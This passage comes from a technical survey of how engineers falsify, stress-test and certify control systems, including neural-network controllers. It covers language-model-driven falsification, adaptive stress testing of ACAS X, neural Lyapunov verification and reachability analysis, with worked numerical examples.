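Whenever the formula led to a violation, they ran the same input with the real network and adjusted the formula if the network passed. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, instead replace the whole system under test with equations fitted to recorded runs. They calculate the worst input for those equations and try it on the original system. If it causes no failure, they add the run to the data and fit the equations again. On benchmarks from a yearly falsification competition, this took orders of magnitude fewer runs of the original system than optimisation methods that don't model its dynamics.

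The final check removes false alarms, so any violation that passes it does occur in the simulated loop, however crude the stand-in was. But the check can't find failures that are missing from the stand-in, because the search never proposes them.

A search can also keep finding the same failure. Shi and colleagues' full specification sets four requirements, limiting the car's heading to 90° and its distance to 2 metres on either side. In 50 trials, an established tool, PSY-TaLiRo, found violations of both heading limits but neither distance limit. An engineer who treated those results as a complete list of failures would have fixed the heading and left the car able to drive into a canal. Shi and colleagues' tool targets one requirement at a time, usually the one that has come closest to failing but sometimes one picked at random. Across eight control systems, it found violations of more than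 twice as many separate requirements as PSY-TaLiRo and found each violation about 13 times faster.

### Language models as searchers

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimisation algorithm with a language model. The prompt contains the specification, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten runs, each with its robustness value and the time at which the worst margin occurred. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

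They tried this on 21 specifications from the 2025 competition, with ten attempts at each and at most 100 simulations per attempt, while competing tools had up to 1,500. Ranked by success rate and then by average number of simulations, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini came first on 14 of the 21, including two ties. On six specifications, its first input caused a violation in all ten attempts. A language model can infer from the word "throttle" how to make a car go fast, whereas an ordinary optimiser has no information before its first run. For the speed limit, the written reasoning of a second, open model began "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

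An experiment with a smaller model supports this explanation for the transmission benchmark. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number and left out the specification, the model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one attempt out of ten. With the input names and the specification, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. But this information cannot explain every success. Even with the numbered prompt, the model violated one specification for a neural-network controller on the first simulation, probably because its default guess happened to be a good one. Random sampling never violated that specification. These benchmarks have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

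On four specifications, gpt-5-mini found no violation in any attempt, while the competing tool FReaK found violations of all four every time. The model took about 82 seconds to propose each input for the transmission benchmark, so the method makes most sense when each simulation is slow or expensive. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the study, and gpt-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results probably understate what language models can now do.

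### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification accepts any failure, however unlikely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely failure instead. They treat the simulator as a decision process, in which a learning program plays against the controller:

1. The state s is everything in the simulation at one moment, including positions, speeds and the controller's own memory.
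2. The program picks an action x, which is the disturbance for the next step, such as a gust or a turn by another pilot.
3. The simulator advances one step and the program receives a reward.
4. This repeats until a failure occurs or time runs out. The program then starts again and gradually favours actions that led to higher total rewards.

The reward has three cases:

- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is how likely that disturbance is in that state
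- a fixed bonus, zero or more, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is how far it was from one

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the step rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. A failure that needs one disturbance of probability 0.01 lowers the total reward by 4.6 points, while one that needs three disturbances of probability 0.1 lowers it by 6.9, so the program selects the first. If the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, any failure scores higher than any near miss. Once the program has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

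#### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as a compiled program, so the team could neither read nor set the program's internal state. Instead, they had the search choose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so a list of seeds can stand for the hidden state.

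The search builds a tree of seed lists. At each branch it usually picks the seed with the highest score, which is the seed's average reward so far plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and then updates the averages along the path.

The team ran 2,000 iterations of the search on each of 100 encounters between two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic. A failure meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found a failure in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so by the time a pilot obeyed the instruction to climb, the other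 aircraft was above.

The 18% is the search's success rate and a poor guide to how often ACAS X fails. Lee and colleagues also quote ordinary simulations of almost six million encounters, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 0.017% of cases. The search can only find failures that are likely under its disturbance model, and the ones it found were less realistic than "likely" implies. In some, a pilot flew hard against the instruction before obeying it. The simulator also left out the earlier traffic alerts that would have warned pilots not to make sudden manoeuvres.

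With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and an instruction to climb at the same rate, so they did not separate as they closed in on each other. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. The search found it without using that knowledge, which is good evidence that the method works.

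Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. Each search used 2,700 starting situations; 10 led to a failure of ACAS X alone, and 22 to a failure of TCAS alone. This made them more confident that ACAS X is safer. But if the two systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, and the search may be better at breaking one system than the other. The millions of random encounters, in which ACAS X had about a fifth fewer near-collisions, are much stronger evidence. The stress tests were more useful for showing the developers where the remaining failures were.

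#### Trained adversaries at sea

Lee and colleagues' search starts from scratch for every encounter. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues instead trained a reusable adversary in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026). It steers two ships towards a third, which has a collision-avoidance system. To keep the traffic plausible, the adversary can choose at most five waypoints for each ship, with limited turns, and it loses reward for abrupt changes of course. The simulation joins separately built modules whose internal states are hidden, so the adversary keeps a memory of its past observations.

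After 10 million training steps, which took about five days, the adversary caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on, so the score does not show how it would do in new traffic. Sitorus and colleagues argue that the memory helps, but the evidence is weak. Over five training runs each, adversaries with memory averaged 66.8% and otherwise similar ones without it averaged 65.2%, and those without memory did better in three of the five.

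Changing the controller had a much larger effect. The original collision-avoidance system turned the ship to starboard. When Sitorus and colleagues replaced it with a version that turned to port, the same adversary's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. Most of this drop occurred because the adversary had been trained against the starboard version, not because turning to port was safer. After another 10 million steps of training against both versions, the adversary caused collisions in 55% of situations with either one.

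### From failures to a failure probability

Importance sampling lets testers search for failures and still estimate how often they occur. Let x again be the whole sequence of disturbances in a run and p(x) its likelihood in real use. Let f(x) now be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the average of f(x) when x is drawn from p.

With n plain random runs, the relative error of the estimated failure probability is about 1/√(n·P_fail). If the failure probability is one in a million, a relative error of 10% requires about 10^8 runs, which yield about 100 failures. A simulator that completes 10,000 runs a second would finish in less than three hours, but one that takes a second per run would need about three years.

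In importance sampling, testers draw the runs from another distribution, q, that produces failures more often. They then weight each failure by its likelihood under p divided by its likelihood under q, which corrects for the oversampling:

P_fail ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Suppose that a failure has a probability of one in a million under p, and that it happens in half of all runs under q. In the simplest case, every failing run then has a weight of 2 × 10^−6. After 10,000 runs, the tester has about 5,000 failures and an estimate of 10^−6 with a relative error of about 1%. Plain sampling would need 10 billion runs for the same precision.

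#### The missed failure mode

Now suppose that the controller can fail in two ways. Failure A has a probability of 1 × 10^−6 and failure B 4 × 10^−6. The tester's search found only A, so q produces A in half of all runs and never produces B. The 10,000 runs give the same answer as before, 10^−6 with an error of about 1%. The true failure probability is 5 × 10^−6, so the estimate is five times too low. The tester cannot tell this from the data, because the error bar describes only the random scatter among the runs that q can produce.

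The formula is unbiased only if q can produce every failure that p can. A common remedy is to draw some of the runs from p itself. If a tenth of the runs come from p, the estimates average out to the right answer over many campaigns, but almost every individual estimate is still wrong. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs now come from p, and they have a 0.4% chance of including failure B. In the other 99.6% of campaigns, the tester still reports about 10^−6. In a campaign that does hit B, that one run has a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate up to about 0.001, which is 200 times too high.

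A separate set of plain runs is a better check. Three million of them would produce failure B about 12 times. If they produced no failure outside A, the 3/n bound would limit the combined probability of all the failures the search had missed to about one in a million. Three million runs is far fewer than the 10^8 plain runs needed without importance sampling, but it is still a lot for a slow simulator.

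#### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues combined trained adversaries with these weights in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated background cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. Most moments of driving are harmless and the adversary learns almost nothing from them, so the team cut them out of the training data and joined the critical moments together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster and kept the accident rate estimate unbiased.

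The estimate still depends on the model of normal driving that supplies p, and on the background cars producing every important kind of accident often enough. The background cars must also suit the vehicle under test, because testing becomes less efficient when that vehicle differs from the one the testers had in mind. A follow-up by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning*, addresses this by combining several stand-in vehicles and adjusting the mixture. The drop from 68% to 19% at sea is a severe form of the same problem. Sitorus and colleagues also have no weights, since their reward for plausible steering is not a measured likelihood of ship traffic, so their success rates cannot be converted into a collision rate.

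### Breaking the design assumptions

For a designed controller, control theory gives guarantees that hold under stated assumptions, so testers can target those assumptions rather than just look for a crash. *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2023) defines stress testing as generating tests that break them. It focuses on the assumption that a simplified, linear model describes the physics well enough, and evaluates the tests on a drone, an electric motor and an aircraft.

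Murray and Åström's cruise control shows how this works. Their derivation assumes that the throttle stays between its stops at 0 and 1. Let u be the throttle setting that the rule requests, before the stops limit it. The assumption then has a robustness value of its own:

ρ = min over t of the smaller of u_t and 1 − u_t

On the 4° hill this value is positive but small, because the throttle opens almost fully. On the 6° hill it is negative, and a falsification tool could find the slope where it changes sign.

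Breaking an assumption doesn't mean the car has failed. The 1600 kg car can still hold its speed on the 6° hill, but the engineer needs evidence other than the calculation to show that it does. If the car failed while every assumption held, the engineer would look for a mistake in the derivation or the code.

A learned controller often has no such list of assumptions to target. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) looked for explicit limits in 62 controllers built in Simulink, a widely used engineering tool. Half were traditional, and half contained a learned or other AI component. Blocks that impose limits or similar effects, such as capping a command, appeared in 32.3% of the traditional controllers and 12.9% of the AI-enabled ones. They conclude that such limits largely disappear from AI-enabled models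 and that safety is handled in training instead, where it is harder to trace.

The numbers support a narrower conclusion because 23 of the 31 AI-enabled controllers used deep reinforcement learning and shared one template, and none of these had such a block. Four of the other eight did, a higher share than among the traditional controllers. The study also counted blocks by type, so it would miss a limit written as ordinary code inside a general-purpose block. It did not test whether any of the controllers failed.

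If a controller has no written limits, the nearest substitute is the range of conditions it was trained on. For a robot trained on slopes of up to 20°, testers can try a 25° slope, or a 15° slope with less friction than any in training. But these tests don't go beyond a guaranteed safe range, because training on a range of slopes never proved that the robot was safe on them.

### What a failed search proves

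Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 encounters. They wrote that they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The search method converges on the best answer as the number of iterations grows without limit, but that does not guarantee it will have found that answer after 2,000.

One gear specification in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' study shows how misleading a failed search can be. Their language model found no violation in 1,000 simulations over ten attempts. Failing inputs were rare, and random sampling found a violation in only three of ten attempts, or roughly one per 4,400 simulations. FReaK's method was better suited to finding them, and it broke the specification in all ten attempts, after 2.4 simulations on average.

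A search's good record on similar controllers doesn't show that its results on a new one are reliable either. Sitorus and colleagues' adversary had caused 68 collisions in 100 situations before it was run against the version that turned to port, but its results on that version were misleading. Training or tuning the search afresh on each new controller and comparing several search methods is a more useful check, although methods that agree may all have missed the same failures.

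A search that finds no failures can prove that none exist only if it comes with a guarantee about the cases it did not run. As with a grid, engineers can provide that guarantee if they know how fast the robustness value changes between runs. Suppose they can prove that each extra 1 m/s of steady side wind moves the car at most 0.1 metres further from the centre line. A run in a 5 m/s wind with a robustness value of 0.4 metres rules out a failure at every wind speed from 1 to 9 m/s, if everything else stays the same. A run with a value of 0.05 metres rules out failures only within 0.5 m/s on either side, so the search needs many more runs where the car comes close to the limit.

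This calculation is valid only if the figure of 0.1 metres is proven. If the engineer only estimated it from the runs, they could still miss a failure caused by a sudden change between two tested wind speeds. For a loop containing a neural network, a proven figure is often so conservative that each run covers very little. Exhaustive search backwards from the failing states avoids sampling, because it ends only when it has accounted for every state from which the modelled system could reach a failure.

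## Measuring and proving a stability envelope

Even a controller that passes every test has a limit beyond which it cannot return the machine to stable operation. Engineers call the region inside that limit an envelope, but they use the word for three different things.

### Three meanings of "envelope"

The most familiar kind of envelope is a box of operating limits. Weiser's *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* gives the limits for HAP-ALPHA, an uncrewed solar aircraft with a 27-metre wingspan from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In normal flight, its airspeed should stay between 9 and 11 m/s and its roll angle within 10° of level. In gusts, the limits widen to 6.5–14.5 m/s and 15°. According to Antonakis and Kraïem's *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, engineers usually set such limits by hand from test data and then tune extra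 software to keep the aircraft inside them. The limits specify where the aircraft should stay, but they don't show that the controller can keep it there.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop settles at its target. An aircraft that starts in this region ends up in steady flight, though it may exceed an operating limit on the way.

An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. A satellite that wobbles forever within 2° of its target stays in an invariant set but never settles.

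A stability envelope has to combine these ideas: from any start inside it, the machine stays within its limits and settles.

### A plant with one state

The differences show up in a very small example. Let x be the deviation from a target, x' the rate at which it changes, and u the controller's command:

x' = ax + u

With a = 1 and no control, any deviation grows. The controller commands u = −2x, but the actuator cannot deliver more than 1 in either direction.

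When |x| is 0.5 or less, the actuator can deliver the full command, so x' = x − 2x = −x and the deviation dies away. When |x| is above 0.5, the actuator is at its stop. For positive x, this gives x' = x − 1, which is negative if x is below 1 and positive if x is above 1. The system therefore settles from every start with |x| below 1 and diverges from every start with |x| above 1. If |x| is exactly 1, the system stays where it is, so the set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant even though the system never settles from its two end points.

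A Lyapunov function turns this reasoning into a form that also works for larger systems. Take V = x², which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is V' = 2x·x', so

- V' = −2x² when |x| ≤ 0.5
- V' = 2|x|(|x| − 1) when 0.5 < |x| < 1

Both are negative except at x = 0. A run that starts at 0.9 has V = 0.81, and V can only fall, so the run never leaves |x| ≤ 0.9. V also cannot level off above zero, because it is still falling at every level between 0 and 0.81. The run must therefore settle at x = 0, and the same argument works for every start below 1.

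Now suppose the real machine has a = 1.25. With the actuator at its stop, x' = 1.25x − 1, which is negative only when x < 0.8, so the region of attraction shrinks to |x| < 0.8.

If an engineer tests the a = 1 model with starts drawn uniformly from |x| ≤ 0.9, every run will settle. After 3,000 runs, the clean-run formula gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure probability. That limit is correct only for the simulated plant. On the real machine, the 11% of starts with |x| between 0.8 and 0.9 all diverge. A proof can allow for the uncertainty in a if the engineer knows its range. For |x| < 0.8, V falls for every a up to 1.25, so this smaller region is safe on all of those plants.

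If the engineer only needs the state to stay within limits, a barrier certificate is enough. This is a function that is negative inside the limits, zero at the edge and positive outside, and that decreases over time whenever the state is at the edge. For the limit |x| ≤ 0.9, one candidate is B = x² − 0.81. At the edge, B' = 2 × 0.9 × (0.9a − 1). With a = 1 this is −0.18, so the state cannot cross the edge. With a = 1.25 it is +0.225, so B is not a valid certificate.

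Some systems also use barrier functions during operation. Antonakis and Kraïem describe a filter for a simulated missile that changes each command as little as possible while keeping the state inside a safe set. Its guarantee depends on the model being right. Protection software based on reinforcement learning needs less hand tuning but has no such guarantee, and they say the lack of one currently keeps it out of industrial use in aerospace.

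### Gain and phase margins

Engineers have traditionally measured the safety of a designed linear controller by how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the response can change. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where a signal goes round the loop without growing or shrinking.

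In the example with a = 1, the controller's gain of 2 can fall to 1 before deviations stop dying away. Engineers write this halving as 6 decibels (dB). The phase margin is 60°, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.6 seconds if time is in seconds.

Both figures describe the loop's behavior near its target. If the actuator could deliver only 0.1 instead of 1, the margins would stay the same, but the region of attraction would shrink to |x| < 0.1.

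NASA engineers encountered this problem in a controller that was designed rather than learned. In *Analysis of Control Strategies for Aircraft Flight Upset Recovery*, Crespo, Kenny and colleagues designed controllers for a model of a small twin-engine jet, with gain margins of more than 6 dB and phase margins of more than 60°. One controller, tuned for cruising flight, followed commands well in normal conditions. When the nose was higher relative to the airflow, the simulated aircraft oscillated in pitch and became unstable in roll and yaw.

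They also measured how far from level flight the aircraft could start and still recover. They expanded an eight-dimensional box of starting states until a search found a state at its edge from which the aircraft broke one of 15 requirements, such as a limit on lost altitude. With this controller and constant pilot commands, the box measured 35.9 on their scale. With the control surfaces fixed and only the throttle automatic, it measured 42.1. Neither method recovered the aircraft from inverted flight, but only the controller flew it into the ground. Either box could be too large, because the search may have missed a closer failure, but the controller's good margins were still no sign of a large envelope.

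Margins are even harder to apply to a neural network. A linear controller multiplies each error by a fixed gain, so one calculation describes the whole loop until something saturates. A network's effective gain can differ at every state. Engineers can calculate the network's slope at the target and get margins from that, but those margins hold only near the target, and the calculation does not show how far they extend.

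### Estimating an envelope from samples

The simplest way to measure a region of attraction is to draw random starting points from a box, simulate them and count how many settle. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 starting points from |x| ≤ 2 in the example with a = 1. About half settle, so the estimated length of the region is half the box's length of 4, or 2. The standard error is 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1000), about 0.06, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.88 to 2.12.

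This error bar covers only the random error from sampling the starts. The region on the plant with a = 1.25 has a length of 1.6, far outside the interval. The error bar also applies to the size of the whole region, so the tester cannot use it to predict whether a particular untested start will settle. The length of the runs also affects the result. A start at 0.999 takes about six seconds to get back to 0.5, so a tester who stops every run after five seconds would count it as a failure.

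Sampling becomes less efficient as the number of states grows. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, a system with four states. The region of attraction they found filled less than 1% of the box they trained in, so on average fewer than ten of 1,000 random starts in the box would fall inside that region.

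In *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft*, Yin, Chu and colleagues (2020) sampled flights instead of starting states to search for every state that a tailless fighter can both reach from steady flight and return from within a set time. They simulated flights forwards and backwards in time from steady flight, using extreme control inputs because those move the aircraft furthest. The resulting envelope had seven dimensions, while earlier numerical methods were limited to four directly and six by splitting up the problem.

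The method scores each state from 0, "totally unsafe", to 1, "totally safe", according to how densely the simulated flights end up around it. The score depends on how the simulation sampled the controls, so it is not a probability of recovery. It also describes what the aircraft can do with well-chosen inputs, so a particular controller may recover from fewer states.

### Training and checking a neural Lyapunov function

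For a neural-network controller and a plant with several states, nobody can usually guess a formula for V. Researchers therefore train a second network to act as V. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train it together with the controller:

1. They build V so that it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the network's weights are. One way is to take the absolute difference between the network's output and its output at the target, and add a term that grows with distance. Only the requirement that V falls at every time step is left to check.
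2. They attack the pair. Starting from random states in a box, an algorithm follows the gradient towards states where V fails to fall fast enough or the next state leaves the box.
3. They add these counterexamples to the training data and adjust both networks to remove the violations. A separate term in the training objective rewards a larger region.
4. They repeat this until the attack finds no more violations.
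5. A verification program, α,β-CROWN, checks the condition for every state in the box.

Without the reward for size, the networks could meet the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) note that training both networks from random weights often does not converge, so they first teach the controller to imitate a designed linear one.

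The attack is a falsification search, so it doesn't prove stability when it finds no violation. The proof comes from the final check, which calculates bounds over whole regions. In the one-state example with a = 1, x' lies between −0.4 and −0.3 for all x from 0.6 to 0.7, so V' = 2x·x' is at most 2 × 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.36. The true maximum is −0.42, so the bound is slightly loose, but it is negative and the whole interval passes. If a bound is positive, the program splits the region and checks each part.

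This procedure never finishes at the target. For x from 0 to 0.1, x' lies between −0.1 and 0, so the bound on V' is 0, which is not negative. However many times the program halves the interval, one piece still touches zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the target unchecked, as do Li and colleagues. Under some further conditions, the proof can then show that the system gets close to its target, but not that it settles exactly on it. This makes little practical difference for most machines.

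Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, close the gap by separately proving stability in a small region around the target, using a quadratic function like x². The 2025 paper *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* also certifies every state in its domain, including those near the target.

Even if V falls everywhere in a box, the box may not be a region of attraction, because a run can leave it while V is still falling. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of V in a layer just outside the box. A run that starts in the box with V below that value cannot get out, because V would have to rise. This method leaves out the corners of the box. In an example from Yang and colleagues, every step moves the state 10% closer to the centre of a square, so every start in the square settles, but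 the method certifies only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. Yang and colleagues check directly that the next state stays in the box, which lets them certify the whole square.

### Certified regions and run times

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, improved on these results by training the networks on the verifier's bounds as well as on individual counterexamples. The table gives some of their results. The third column is the certified region's volume as a share of the box they searched. The fourth converts this into a width by comparing the sides of a smaller box with the certified region's volume to those of the full box.

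| System | Dimensions | Share of volume | Equivalent width | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 94% | 1.8 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 8.4% | 54% | 2.7 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane, state known | 6 | 1.0% | 46% | 49 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane, state estimated from lidar | 8 | 0.11% | 43% | 0.8 h |

Shares of volume make the larger systems look worse than they are, since a region half as wide in each of eight directions has only 0.4% of the volume. They also exaggerate improvements. For the lidar drone, the certified region was 164 times larger by volume than that of Yang and colleagues, but about 1.9 times wider in each direction. The check took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9.

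The proof for the lidar drone has eight dimensions because it covers four states and the error in the estimate of each. The drone's box is small, reaching only 10 centimetres above and below the target height. The verifier examined 12 subregions for the pendulum and 2.7 billion for this drone. It finished the drone in 0.8 hours by reusing the subdivisions from training, but without them it had not finished after 12 hours.

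Other groups report similar computing times. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it took one to two hours on a CPU, and five to eight minutes on a GPU, to check that V decreases for a drone moving in a vertical plane. An older general-purpose solver, dReal, timed out on two of four attempts at a simpler system, a pendulum.

Liu, Meng and colleagues came closer to the true boundary in small systems. They trained V to approximate the solution of Zubov's equation, which reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. For a standard two-state oscillator, they certified 95.6% of the true region, against 94.2% for the older sum-of-squares method, which uses polynomials. For a simple power-grid model, they certified 82.5%, against 18.5% for sum-of-squares. Neither system contained a neural controller, so these results show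 how good a neural Lyapunov function can be when the loop is simple. Li and colleagues also used the equation to train controllers, and report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of earlier ones.

A proof gives a lower limit on the size of the region, and sampling can give an upper limit. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports both for three systems. The proved levels of its V-like function were 0.0350, 0.0170 and 0.0002, while samples reached a constraint at 0.0417, 0.0188 and 0.0019. The true limit is therefore at most about 20% above the proved level for the first two systems. For the third, a drone, it could be almost ten times the proved level, and the verifier used up its computing budget at the next level it tried.

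The number of states remains the main obstacle. Liu, Meng and colleagues certified a system with 20 states, but it consisted of ten weakly linked oscillators with two states each, which they could partly analyse one at a time. The check still took 13 hours on a laptop. The NASA jet model has 278 states, not counting any that a controller would add.

Researchers now use Lyapunov checks to compare verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes one for a drone, but replaces the drone's equations with a small neural network that approximates them, because many verifiers cannot handle functions such as sines. A proof on this benchmark is about the approximation. (Verification programs can also contain errors of their own.)

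#### A statistical substitute for proof

For larger systems, *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee instead of certainty. It directs many random searches towards the states where V' is highest, keeps the highest value from each batch and fits an extreme-value curve to those values. The curve has a finite end point, which estimates the true maximum of V'. The method accepts the region if the upper confidence limit on that end point is negative. It did so for a system with 500 states within ten minutes, at a stated confidence of 99.99%.

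The 99.99% confidence level is valid only if the searches have spread out as the theory requires and V' has a suitably shaped peak. If every search misses a narrow peak, the curve describes the wrong maximum, and the stated confidence does not include this risk. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite runs generally cannot rule this out, and call the result a conditional certificate.

The 500-state system was also linear. A standard matrix calculation can establish the stability of such a system in seconds, so the test shows that the method is fast, but not that it works on difficult nonlinear plants. On a two-state nonlinear system, the method accepted 83% of the true region, while an exact check with the same V certified 95%.

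### Certificates fitted to data

Fitting V to data without checking it anywhere else guarantees only that the condition holds at the data points. If those points are a fresh random sample, the clean-run formula also puts an upper bound on the share of states that violate the condition.

That is weaker than it sounds, because a few bad states can affect many runs. Suppose a fault makes the controller in the one-state example output zero whenever x is between 0.600 and 0.601. In this band x grows, so every run that starts between 0.6 and 1 gets stuck there. The band fills only 0.05% of the region of attraction, so a check of V' at 1,000 random states would miss it 61% of the time, even though 20% of runs from random starting states no longer settle. Simulating full runs from the same 1,000 states would reveal the fault, because about 200 of them would fail.

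Some fitted certificates require even less. Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, fitted a Lyapunov function to the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that hit severe turbulence in 2024. The theory behind the method, input-to-state stability, requires V to fall whenever the deviation is large compared with the disturbance. Shen simplifies this to

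V' ≤ ε

where ε is the smallest non-negative number that makes the statement true at every sampled point. For a stretch of normal flight, ε was 4.89, and Shen concludes that the aircraft was stable during that time.

The conclusion does not follow, because any finite record satisfies this condition for some ε, and a positive ε allows V to keep growing. In the one-state example with a = 1.25, a run that starts at 0.9 diverges, but V' never exceeds 2.63 until x reaches 1.5, so V = x² with ε = 2.63 would "certify" the run. Shen's method also produced a certificate for the beginning of the incident, with an ε of 2.35, but training failed to produce one for the incident itself. Shen rightly points out that this failure does not prove instability, since training may have missed a suitable function.

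A controller learned from data can be proven stable if a check follows training. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* gives the example of a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. After training, dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over a whole region of states. The paper also finds numerically that the Lyapunov function V falls over a larger area, and takes this to suggest that the true region of attraction is larger than the proven one. That is plausible, but a run can leave such an area while V is still falling, so the states outside the proven region are not certified.

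### Clearing a flight controller

DLR engineers assessed a designed controller for a real aircraft, HAP-ALPHA. They first checked disk margins on the linear model, which measure how much gain and phase can change together. They then moved to a full simulation with a flexible airframe, actuators, sensor delays and noise. Weiser describes three steps at this stage, which together take less than a day on a standard computer.

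The first step is a grid of tests covering commands, gusts and wind, and faults such as a stuck rudder. Each test runs at several speeds and altitudes, and a program compares the results with the requirements. About 4% failed. In some of these, the protection software had overridden a command as intended, but the program counted this as poor tracking. In many of the others, a gust pushed the aircraft past its limits faster than full deflection of the control surfaces could correct.

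The tests exercised every part of the control software but deliberately left out one fault, in which the elevator swings to its stop and jams. The aircraft is lost immediately when this happens, so testing it would have shown nothing about the controller. The 95% pass rate for fault tests does not include this fault.

The second step is a search for the worst case. An optimisation program varied altitude, speed, gust shape and direction, and the centre of gravity, and changed six aerodynamic properties by up to 15%. It looked for conditions that would push six quantities past their limits and found them for three. The load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, reached 2.39 against a limit of 2. The aircraft also went 8% over its maximum speed in one case and fell below its stall speed in another. The bending loads on the wing and tail stayed within their limits.

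In the third step, Weiser took the aircraft properties from each of the three violations, plus the nominal ones, and ran 3,000 random simulations with each set. No run exceeded a load factor of 2.39, the worst case from the search. Weiser chose 3,000 runs to show a failure probability below one in a thousand, which matches the clean-run formula at 95% confidence. But that figure applies only to load factors above 2.39, not to the actual limit of 2, which some runs exceeded. Every run also contained a severe gust, so these probabilities are per gust encounter, not per flight.

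The random runs were most useful for finding the cause of the problem. The load factor exceeded its limit about equally often with all four sets of aircraft properties, so the gusts were responsible and retuning the controller would probably not help. Weiser's solution is to fly only in calmer conditions. The team already planned to fly only under close weather surveillance, so it simulated gentler gusts than those in the airliner standard, with half the standard's design gust speed at low altitude.

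The clearance rests on linear margins, simulated tests and weather restrictions, which together do not prove that the full nonlinear aircraft is stable. The three simulation steps would work the same way for a neural-network controller, since they only require running the code, but the linear margins would not carry over as directly. Methods for certifying a region of attraction have so far handled systems of up to eight dimensions, and an aircraft model of this size is beyond them.

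## Proving that the closed loop avoids failure

A collision-avoidance system has to keep two aircraft apart, but it does not have to settle at an equilibrium. For requirements like this, engineers can use reachability analysis, which needs no Lyapunov function. It calculates a set that contains every state the closed loop could enter from the given initial states, then checks whether that set includes an unsafe state.

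### Following a set instead of a single run

A simulation follows one starting state at a time. A reachability tool follows a whole set of them:

1. It begins with a set of starting states, often a box that gives a range for each variable.
2. It calculates bounds on the commands that the network could give anywhere in that set.
3. It calculates where those commands could take the plant by the next time step.
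4. It encloses the result in a simple shape, such as a new box. This over-approximation may include states that the system cannot reach, but it must not leave out any that it can.
5. It checks whether the new shape overlaps the unsafe set. If not, it returns to step 2 with the new shape.

If no shape touches the unsafe set before the last time step, no run from the starting set can fail within that time. The proof covers infinitely many starting states but usually only a limited period, called the horizon. If a new shape fits inside the previous one, the system can never leave that previous shape, so the proof holds for all time.

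The one-state plant x' = x + u, with the command u = −2x limited to between −1 and 1, shows how the enclosures can become too large. Suppose that the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and that each step is roughly

next x = x + 0.1 × (x + u) = 1.1x + 0.1u

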